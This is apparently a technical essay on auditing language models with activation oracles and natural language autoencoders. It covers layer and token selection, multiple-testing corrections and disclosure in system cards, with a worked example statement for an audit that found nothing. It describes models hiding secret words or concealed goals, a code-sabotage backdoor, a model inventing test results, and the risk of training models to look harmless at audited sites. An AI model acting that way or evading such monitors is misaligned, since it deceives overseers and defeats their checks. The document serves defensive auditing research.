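An activation oracle can read many tokens at once, so its user has to decide how many to provide. Near the bottom of the oracle, Karvonen and colleagues add each activation $v$ to the activation $h$ of its own placeholder token, after scaling it to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling prevents an attention sink from overwhelming the other inputs. Because the activations stay separate, the oracle can in principle ignore the irrelevant ones, which is impossible after averaging.

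Karvonen and colleagues compared giving the oracle a whole prompt with giving it one carefully chosen token, in four tasks where the answer was not readable in the prompt. In one task, the model had learned facts about invented people, and the prompt contained only a person's name. In another, the model followed a hidden instruction encoded in the prompt. In a third, the model had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it. The whole prompt worked better in these three tasks.

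The fourth task reversed the ranking. It used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The best input was a single token, the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Given the whole prompt, an oracle with narrower training was 4.4% accurate, no better than guessing from the list of 20 words, which would score 5%. Given only the marker, it was 21.6% accurate.

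The likely reason is that the information about the secret is at the marker, where the model prepares its reply. The prompt, "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", contains no clue to the secret, and most of its tokens give the oracle material about demands and words. Bazzani and Mossing's NLA also named secret words most often at the start of the assistant's turn. A hidden instruction is several words long and a name can cover several tokens, so reading a single token is more likely to miss part of what the oracle needs.

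Giving the oracle an intermediate number of tokens can also work. On the gender task, using the last ten tokens, which include the markers between turns, raised accuracy from 0.970 to 0.995.

The researchers could discover all this only because they knew the secrets. They say the choice of tokens may be hard to tune in a real audit, where the answers aren't known, and they recommend using the whole prompt by default. That is sensible for most of their tasks, but the narrowly trained oracle did much worse with the whole prompt when it had to find a secret word.

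### Which layers reveal a secret word

The best layer also varied more in the secret-keeping tasks than in simple ones. On ordinary classification questions, such as identifying the topic of a headline, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles worked about equally well from 25% to 75% of the way up the model, including at depths they had not been trained on, but much worse at the bottom. On the secret-keeping tasks, activations from the middle of the model worked better than those from 75% of the way up.

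The preference for middle layers does not hold for every model. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested the secret-word task at every layer of four models. They gave the oracle the last ten tokens of the prompt and asked 100 questions per layer. Each oracle had been trained on layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of depth.

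| Model | Number of layers | Layers where the word was readable | Best layer | Accuracy at best layer | Accuracy at best trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 9 to 32 | 28 | 50% | 47% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | about 37 to 58 | 51 | 38% | 35% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | about 10 to 21 | 13 | 33% | 28% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 31 to 59 | 40 | 56% | 53% |

A wide band of layers works in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B. Accuracy in Gemma-3-27B stays between 50% and 56% from layer 31 to layer 59, so an auditor who picked almost any layer in the upper half would do well. The exact layer also matters little within the bands of the other two models. With 100 questions per layer, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the sweep can't show that the best layer is better than the best of the trained layers.

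A layer outside the band can give much worse results. Gemma-2-9B's band ends around the midpoint, while Qwen3.6-27B's begins above it. The usual choice of half depth gave only 6% accuracy in Qwen3.6-27B, which is about chance. An auditor who tried only that layer could have concluded that the model had no secret. Every model had a good layer among the three trained depths, but Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech used known answers to pick the best of the three for three of their oracles. An auditor without those answers would have three sets of guesses and no direct way to tell which to trust.

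A layer can also seem to lack information that it holds because of how the auditor questions the oracle. When the oracle answered in its own words, it named the secret 22% to 43% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers instead had it score each of the 20 possible words, accuracy rose to between 53% and 65%. Even in cases where the oracle had written 20 answers and none contained the secret, scoring the candidates found the right word 23% to 30% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing.

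An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of candidates to score. The paper calls the situation with neither candidates nor labelled examples the hardest, and the most important for auditing.

### Choosing which tokens to describe

Generating descriptions takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know in advance which tokens are worth describing. Earlier studies mostly chose tokens by simple rules. Hu and Greenblatt read only the last position before the answer, and Bowkis and Africa read eight evenly spaced positions per transcript. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested such choices by generating 4,705,657 descriptions, covering every token, and checking which were useful.

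The audits used released NLAs for four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each NLA read one layer, about two-thirds of the way up its model. Two datasets contained prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the text a model is processing. A third, Liars' Bench, contained honest and dishonest replies, and the fourth came from models with secret words. A judge model classified each NLA description separately by whether it concerned the threat in question. Not every model appeared in every dataset, so there were 14 combinations of model and dataset.

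The researchers compared 13 signals available for every token from one run of the model. Some measure how uncertain the model is about the next token, others where attention goes, and others the size of the activation or how much it changes from one token to the next. They also compared them with a ranker that uses only the structure of the chat, meaning whether a token belongs to the system message, the user's message, the reply or the template, and how far along it is.

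The structural ranker had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations. Its AUROC ranged from 0.649 to 0.943, while the best signal's never exceeded 0.796. In most of these tests, the auditor would therefore do better by looking at the layout of the conversation, which doesn't require running the model, than by measuring the model's computation.

One weakness of the signals is that their direction depends on the threat. A model easily predicts the fluent text of an injected instruction, so tokens with high uncertainty are less likely to be part of the injection. But a model that withholds a word is uncertain where the word would go, so tokens with high uncertainty are more likely to reveal the secret. An auditor who assumed the wrong direction would do worse than one who chose tokens at random.

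Attention sinks caused the other weakness. On most of the secret-word models and on Liars' Bench, the strongest signal ranked a token with massive activations first in every transcript, and that token's description was never relevant. This barely affects AUROC, which averages over thousands of tokens, but it ruins an audit limited to one description. Combining two signals usually put a better token first.

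Torrielli and colleagues then gave each method a budget of 5% of the tokens. They counted an audit of a transcript as successful if at least one description was relevant, and divided the success rate by the rate from describing every token:

| Dataset | Structural ranker, one relevant description | Random tokens, one relevant description | Structural ranker, three relevant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
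| OpenPromptInjection | 99.5% | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| Secret words | 95.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| Tensor Trust (prompt injection) | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

On Liars' Bench, the structural ranker kept 81.3% of the success. On the other three datasets, 5% of the tokens kept at least 95.8% of it, but choosing the tokens well helped on only two of those datasets. On Tensor Trust, 68% to 86% of all descriptions counted as relevant, so random tokens did equally well. The model's instructions there were to guard an access code, and the judge could accept a description of a model simply obeying them, even without an attack.

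The last column matters because a single description can be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting claims that recur across tokens. Requiring three relevant descriptions lowers the secret-word figure from 95.8% to 56.8%. The transcripts were also short, with median lengths of 74 to 264 tokens, so a 5% budget meant roughly four to 13 descriptions. The study did not test whether 5% is enough for agent transcripts of many thousands of tokens.

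The secret-word data are good evidence that the descriptions reflect the activations and don't just reconstruct the prompt. The researchers gave identical prompts to models with different secrets, and none of the prompts contained the secret words. At those tokens, the NLAs named the model's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time, even though the NLAs were trained on the original models, before those models were taught a secret. In Llama-3.3-70B, the NLA named the model's word at 21% of the tokens in the user's message and 15% of those in the reply, so the word was not confined to the start of the reply.

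The structural ranker's success depends on knowing the threat in advance. Torrielli and colleagues trained it for each dataset and model on transcripts where the judge had already labelled every description, which required describing every token first. The ranker learned where the relevant material appears in that dataset. In OpenPromptInjection, for example, the injected instruction is always in the user's message. A ranker trained on these transcripts would not have learned to select tokens from a tool's output, where an attacker could also hide an instruction.

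On Liars' Bench, such a ranker may learn to find instructions to lie instead of the intended concept. For Llama-3.3-70B, 67.5% of the relevant descriptions were at tokens in a system message, and most of those messages told the model to lie. A ranker can therefore score well by picking tokens in the instruction, which an auditor could simply read. When a model lies without being instructed to, there is no such message, so the labels from this dataset are of little use for choosing which tokens to describe.

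## How an audit can justify its choice of layers and positions

An auditor who tries many layers and positions will probably find a promising one even if the model is hiding nothing. Statistical corrections can deal with these false positives. But an auditor who tries only a few can easily miss something that is there, and statistical corrections can't recover what was in the passages left unexamined.

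### Four hundred tests and fifty tokens

Suppose an auditor trains probes for a concealed goal at five positions in each layer of an 80-layer model, and tests each probe at the 5% significance level. About 20 of the 400 tests will pass by chance even if the activations contain nothing relevant.

When an audit tests many combinations of layer and position, the best result can look convincing even if none of these sites carries any signal. With 50 positive and 50 negative test transcripts, the AUROC at a site with no signal varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.058, so the highest of 400 independent values would typically be about 0.67. With 500 transcripts of each kind, the highest would still be about 0.55.

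Results at neighbouring layers are correlated, because each layer changes the residual stream only a little. The expected number of false passes is still 20, but they cluster together. In the extreme case, all 80 layers at a position give the same result, so the auditor is effectively running five tests. About 77% of such audits would find nothing, and the other 23% would find at least one position where every layer passes. A long run of successful layers is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent successes.

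Now suppose the auditor uses an NLA on a 5,000-token transcript. The goal is visible only in one passage of 20 tokens, and the auditor describes 50 tokens drawn at random. The chance that all 50 miss the passage is about

$$\left(1-\frac{20}{5000}\right)^{50} \approx 0.82$$

Spacing the tokens evenly helps little at first, but it guarantees a hit once the gap is no longer than the passage:

| Tokens described | Chance of missing the passage, random tokens | Chance of missing it, evenly spaced tokens |
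|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82% | 80% |
| 100 | 67% | 60% |
| 250 | 36% | 0% |
| 700 | 5% | 0% |

Real audits have used far fewer positions. Bowkis and Africa's eight evenly spaced positions would fall in this passage about 3% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues report that descriptions at such generic positions were mostly about the format of the nearby text, and that choosing positions by attention weight did no better than spacing them evenly.

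Landing in the passage isn't enough either, because a description may leave the goal out. Let $f$ be the share of tokens that lie in the passage, and $s$ the chance that a description of one of those tokens reveals the goal. If the $n$ descriptions are independent, the chance of finding nothing is about

$$(1-fs)^n$$

With $s = 0.2$, roughly how often NLAs named a secret word in Torrielli and colleagues' tests, an audit of 50 random tokens finds nothing 96% of the time. The choice of layer affects $s$. At a layer where the tool can't read the goal, $s$ is zero and describing more tokens wastes money.

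### Reasons for reading one site and not another

One advantage of choosing a site by convention is that the auditor can't tune the choice to the results. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on NLAs, gives the usual reasoning for reading activations two-thirds of the way up the model, which is that they already carry meaning there but have not yet turned into a prediction of the next token. This is plausible on average across concepts, but the hidden reward-model motive was missing from the descriptions at that depth and present near the midpoint. An auditor who relies on the convention therefore needs some evidence that it suits the kind of secret the auditor is looking for.

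Torrielli and colleagues criticise choosing positions by convention, but they had to use a conventional layer because each released NLA reads only one. In Llama-3.3-70B, their descriptions cover every position but only one of the 80 layers.

Choosing the site with the best score on labelled data works better when the labels match the target, as they can for requests for help with cyberattacks. An auditor looking for a concealed goal has to use examples of something else, such as lies that researchers instructed a model to tell, and the best layer for detecting those lies may not be the best layer for detecting the goal. High scores can also be too easy to achieve. For example, under von Klinski and colleagues' selection rule, two deception probes would have used layers 4 and 5.

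Causal evidence from patching or steering is stronger because it links a site to the model's behaviour. Both methods need a behaviour that the intervention can change, and patching also needs a pair of prompts that differ in the relevant concept. If a model successfully hides a goal throughout the audit, the auditor has neither. The auditor would have to suspect the goal before constructing the prompts, and by then choosing a site is no longer the main difficulty.

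A theory of where information must pass can rule out some positions. For example, causal masking rules out every token before the relevant text, because those tokens cannot receive information from it. It is much harder to show that information must pass through a particular position, since every token of a reply can attend to all earlier positions. No single token is a bottleneck, including the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A whole layer is a bottleneck when taken across all positions, so an auditor who reads all of it has covered everything that later layers receive. The audit may still miss the concept if later layers compute it or if the tool cannot read the form in which it is represented.

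Covering every layer and position removes the need to choose, but it produces far more text to check. A 5,000-token transcript in an 80-layer model has 400,000 sites. Released NLAs write about 130 tokens per description, so describing every site would take 52 million tokens. Some descriptions contain false claims, so reading all of them also produces more false leads.

An audit that covered every layer and position in a transcript would still miss a goal that is inactive there. A model trained to write flawed code after a certain date may have no trace of that plan in its activations while it summarises an email. The plan is in the weights, and won't show up at any layer or position until an input activates it. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* adds that an NLA would miss a trigger the model can act on but not describe, even when the trigger is active.

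None of these justifications is enough for a secret that nobody has labelled. The best available substitute is to measure how often the whole procedure finds secrets that other people have planted, ideally without telling the auditor what they are. This gives an estimate of $s$. The estimate applies to a real secret only if the model represents it in a similar way to the planted ones, an assumption that the auditor can state openly.

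### Choosing on one dataset and confirming on another

The simplest way to guard against a site that scored well by chance is to test it on new data. In the example with 400 tests, the auditor could pick the site with the highest AUROC, fix that choice, and run one test there on new transcripts. If the activations contain no relevant signal, the AUROC should fall from about 0.67 to about 0.5. The other 399 tests don't affect this result, because the auditor used them only to choose the site. Researchers took this approach in the deception-probe replication described earlier, when they picked a four-token window on one model and fixed it before testing another.

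The two datasets must not share any transcripts. Tokens from one conversation share a topic, a style and often a label, so if some are in each dataset, a probe can succeed by recognising the conversation. Torrielli and colleagues therefore split their data by transcript into five parts. They used four parts to choose the best signal and whether high or low values should count, then scored that choice on the fifth. They repeated this with each part held out in turn.

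An audit can fix its main test in advance even without a second dataset, provided the reason for the choice comes from outside the data being tested. For Liars' Bench and Tensor Trust, Torrielli and colleagues chose a measure of how much the attention heads in a layer differ, because it had done best in a pilot, and treated every other signal as exploratory. For the two datasets where they had no earlier result to guide the choice, they treated all the signals as exploratory, which is more honest than inventing a prediction after the fact.

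An auditor who wants to draw a conclusion from the sweep itself has to correct for the number of sites tested. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 400 tests, 5% becomes 0.0125%. With 50 transcripts of each kind, a site would then need an AUROC of about 0.71 to pass, compared with 0.60 for a single test. The correction keeps the chance of any false pass below 5%, but it is too strict when neighbouring sites give nearly the same result, because it counts them as separate tests.

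Shuffled labels deal with correlated sites more accurately:

1. Shuffle the labels among the transcripts, keeping each transcript's activations together.
2. Train and test the probes again at all 400 sites, and record the highest score.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
4. Count how often the highest shuffled score is at least as high as the highest real one.

If the best score on shuffled data matches or beats the best real score in fewer than 5% of the repetitions, the best site is unlikely to be an accident of the search. The shuffled data contain the same correlations between layers as the real data, so the method doesn't treat 80 similar layers as 80 separate chances. The model has to run only once, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations. Shuffling labels between individual tokens is a weaker check, because it breaks up runs of neighbouring tokens that share a label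 and so understates how high a score can get by luck. It can still expose an error in the scoring code, which is how Torrielli and colleagues used it.

For a map of promising sites, controlling the false discovery rate is more useful than guarding against a single error. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the 400 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at rank $k$, for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{400}\times 0.05$$

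The auditor keeps that site and all those ranked above it. On average, at most 5% of the sites on the list should be false positives, so a list of 40 might contain two. This standard is good for deciding where to look next, but poor for claiming that a particular layer contains deception, because the method doesn't identify which sites are the false positives.

### When the text already gives the answer

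A result can survive all of these corrections and still reveal nothing about the model's computation. *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 1B. The probe classified adjectives in fixed templates as positive or negative, and none of the test adjectives had appeared in training. It scored 100% at layer 0, the input embeddings, before any attention head or MLP had run, and stayed at or near 100% in every later layer.

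Words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" already have similar embeddings, so the probe didn't need the rest of the model. Choosing the layer with the best score would have selected the embeddings. Someone who tested only layer 13 would have seen a score of 100% and might have concluded that the middle of the model computes sentiment.

Leung then changed the label so that it depended on an adjective and a negation together. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" counted as positive, "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative. Neither the adjective nor the negation alone predicts this label. The probe read the average over all tokens, which at the embeddings (layer 0) is only a bag of words, and a linear classifier can't compute the label from that. Accuracy was 50% at layer 0, rose unevenly to 88% by layer 5, and reached 100% by layer 8. Both experiments end at 100%, so only the full curve of accuracy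 across layers distinguishes them.

The shuffled-label control did not expose the problem with the adjectives, because their labels were predictable and the real probe easily beat the shuffled one. The margin between the two peaked at 0.73, so the shuffled probe was right at most 27% of the time there, when guessing would give 50%. Such a large gap from chance, on only 48 test prompts, is a reason to shuffle many times instead of once.

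If an audit reads only the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a probe on the embeddings (layer 0) must score at chance, because the marker's embedding is the same in every transcript. This is true even if the user's message states the answer in plain words, so the right comparison in that case is a classifier that reads the whole text. Torrielli and colleagues applied a similar standard to choosing tokens. They considered a signal from inside the model worth computing only if it beat a ranker that used the layout of the chat.

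Whether an audit must rule out cues in the text depends on its purpose. A misuse detector that responds to alarming words may be useful. But auditors who claim to have found something the model did not express have to show that the text alone doesn't reveal it.

Unsupervised tools need a different control, because there are no labels to shuffle. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation and then used it to recognise the tokens where the feature was active. In larger models, the features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. Scores came close to chance only when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise.

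An auditor can't justify choosing a layer by pointing out that its SAE features are easy to explain, because random networks preserve much of the structure in their input and an SAE can pick that up. Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of trained models tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. A sweep that measured this range would be better evidence of learned computation than one that measured only how well the explanations scored.

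A random model is a rather weak control for a hidden goal, however, because any trained model differs from it in many irrelevant ways. An earlier version of the same model, from before the training under suspicion, is a closer comparison. If both versions are given the same text and only the later one produces descriptions of a hidden goal, the text can't be the source. Torrielli and colleagues' comparison of models with different secret words is persuasive because it uses this design.

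### When an agent chooses the sites

An AI agent can run a large search without the auditor having a clear idea of how large it was. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what individual attention heads and MLPs do. The agent could apply the logit lens, patch activations and inspect attention on prompts and positions it chose itself. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component.

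They tested the agent on six tasks for which human researchers had already published explanations, and used GPT-5 to judge whether the agent's answers matched those explanations. The agent did fairly well. A version that received a fixed set of results and answered in one go did about equally well, so the freedom to choose experiments brought no consistent gain on this measure.

Haklay and colleagues then found several reasons to distrust the measure. When they asked Opus 4.1 about one of the published circuits without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads by layer and number, although it had never mentioned recognising the task during the tests. To test how much it relied on memory, they mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the experimental results. Performance dropped substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. The drop means the agent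 did use the evidence, but its stable performance up to that point could come from memory or from an ability to work with noisy data.

The published answers were not always right either. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head. Across 150 ordinary passages, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time, so an agent that described it accurately could have lost marks.

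An agent's success on a well-known model organism is weak evidence that it can choose sites in a new model, because it may have read in its training data which layer worked. A fairer test would use secrets planted after that data ended. The audit should also log every site the agent tried. An agent that runs fourteen experiments, choosing each based on the last result, is searching for a site that works, and its final answer doesn't show the failed attempts.

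The agent's tools can also influence where it searches. Haklay and colleagues' attention tool left out the first token and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. This can make a dormant head appear to have a clear pattern (see the discussion of attention sinks), and an agent might then use its remaining experiments to explain that pattern.

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no human answers. They swap the weights of two heads and measure how much the model's predictions change, assuming that heads with the same function should be interchangeable. This check can test whether an agent has grouped heads sensibly, but not whether the agent's description of the group is true.

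### What developers disclose

The section on model internals in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an investigator based on Claude that used an NLA to search transcripts for places where the activations differed from what the model had written. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In one transcript, the model claimed that its new strategy for a browser game had won "in my runs", though it had no way to run code. The NLA's descriptions at those tokens indicated that the model had invented the result.

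Anthropic concludes that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern. The section does not give the layer, the number of transcripts, the number of positions or the rule for choosing them. Anthropic does disclose two facts that limit the conclusion. Behavioural monitoring had already flagged the transcripts, so a motive that never led to suspicious behaviour would not have entered the sample. All the activations also came from an early snapshot of the model, and later training could have changed the model's representations.

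The next part of the same card is a useful contrast. To look for sandbagging, Anthropic examined 500 random transcripts from a version without safeguards on chemical and biological tests, and 300 from Mythos 5.1 on cybersecurity tests. A grader model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. A reader can turn these numbers into a bound. If a share $p$ of all such transcripts would have scored higher, the chance of seeing none in $n$ is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% at

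$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 95% confidence, the share is therefore below about 0.6% for the first set and 1% for the second. A reader can't do the same calculation for the NLA section.

Anthropic has disclosed a layer before. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company used an SAE trained about two-thirds of the way up the model. Sections on internals have since become a regular part of Anthropic's cards, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists one in the card for the model released in November. One more sentence in each section would be enough to state the layer and the sampling rule.

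OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to say that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This is a good principle for negative results, although it concerns tests of behaviour. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and called for auditing techniques that go beyond reading that reasoning. If audits come to rely more on activations, the choice of layers and positions will matter more.

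Anthropic states that its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Whatever these rules require, the company has not published the layer in the section on internals. A regulator may be able to ask for it, and Anthropic may already supply it in private. An auditor in California, New York, Illinois or the EU can avoid this uncertainty by writing the layers, positions and sampling rule into the audit contract.

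### The case for asking less

Heavy requirements could make audits rarer without making them much better. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that training one NLA for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips. Repeating that for all 62 layers would take about three months on the same hardware, or about 36,000 chip-hours, not counting the work of describing transcripts. An NLA that reads many layers at once, like Bazzani and Mossing's, would need less compute, but a rule that demanded a full sweep would still prevent most independent groups from doing NLA audits.

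The case for keeping an audit's layers and positions secret is mixed. A developer may not want to reveal how many layers a model has, but it can give the depth as a percentage. A better reason for secrecy is that anyone who knows which sites an audit reads could train a model to look harmless there. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions would have the same effect, even if nobody intended it. To address this, a developer can give the exact sites to an independent auditor and publish them later. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan at the start, which would later prove that nobody had changed it.

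The strongest argument is that many audits look for leads rather than proof. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or Chinese. In one case, a user wrote in English late at night about feeling low and drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared. Researchers then searched the training data and found examples with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language.

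The choice of layer needs no justification in that case, because the training data confirmed the explanation, which would be just as true if the researchers had picked the layer at random. Requiring them to register a plan and correct for multiple tests before following a hunch would have delayed the discovery and added nothing to it.

A negative finding can't be justified in this way, because it leaves nothing to follow up. Its value depends entirely on where the auditors looked and how likely they were to notice something there. The same is true of a rate, such as the share of transcripts in which a model suspects a test. It therefore makes sense to let exploratory audits choose sites freely, but to require a full account of that choice when an audit reports a negative finding or a rate. Stating the layers, the positions and the number of transcripts takes almost no effort, because the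 auditors already know them.

### A statement for an audit that found nothing

The invented statement below is for an 80-layer model. Reading every 20th token guarantees that at least one description falls in any passage of 20 tokens or more. The auditors also ran the procedure on a copy of the model with a planted objective, and it detected the objective in 90% of transcripts. The upper limit $p$ on the share of affected transcripts then comes from solving

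$$(1-0.9\,p)^{300} = 0.05$$

which gives 1.1%. The detection rate is itself an estimate from 50 transcripts and could be as low as 78%, which would raise the limit to 1.3%.

The auditors looked for signs that the model was pursuing a concealed objective in 300 transcripts, drawn at random from one month of internal coding work by the release version. In each transcript, they described the activations at layers 40 and 53 of 80, on the marker that opens every assistant turn and on every 20th token of the replies. They fixed these choices, and the rule for counting a description, before reading any transcript. No transcript met the rule. The same procedure flagged 45 of 50 transcripts from a copy of the model trained to pursue a hidden objective. If the procedure would detect a real concealed objective as often, then with 95% confidence an active one was present in fewer than about 1.1% of that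 month's transcripts. The audit provides no evidence about other layers, other kinds of work, objectives that were inactive in these transcripts, or content that the descriptions cannot express.
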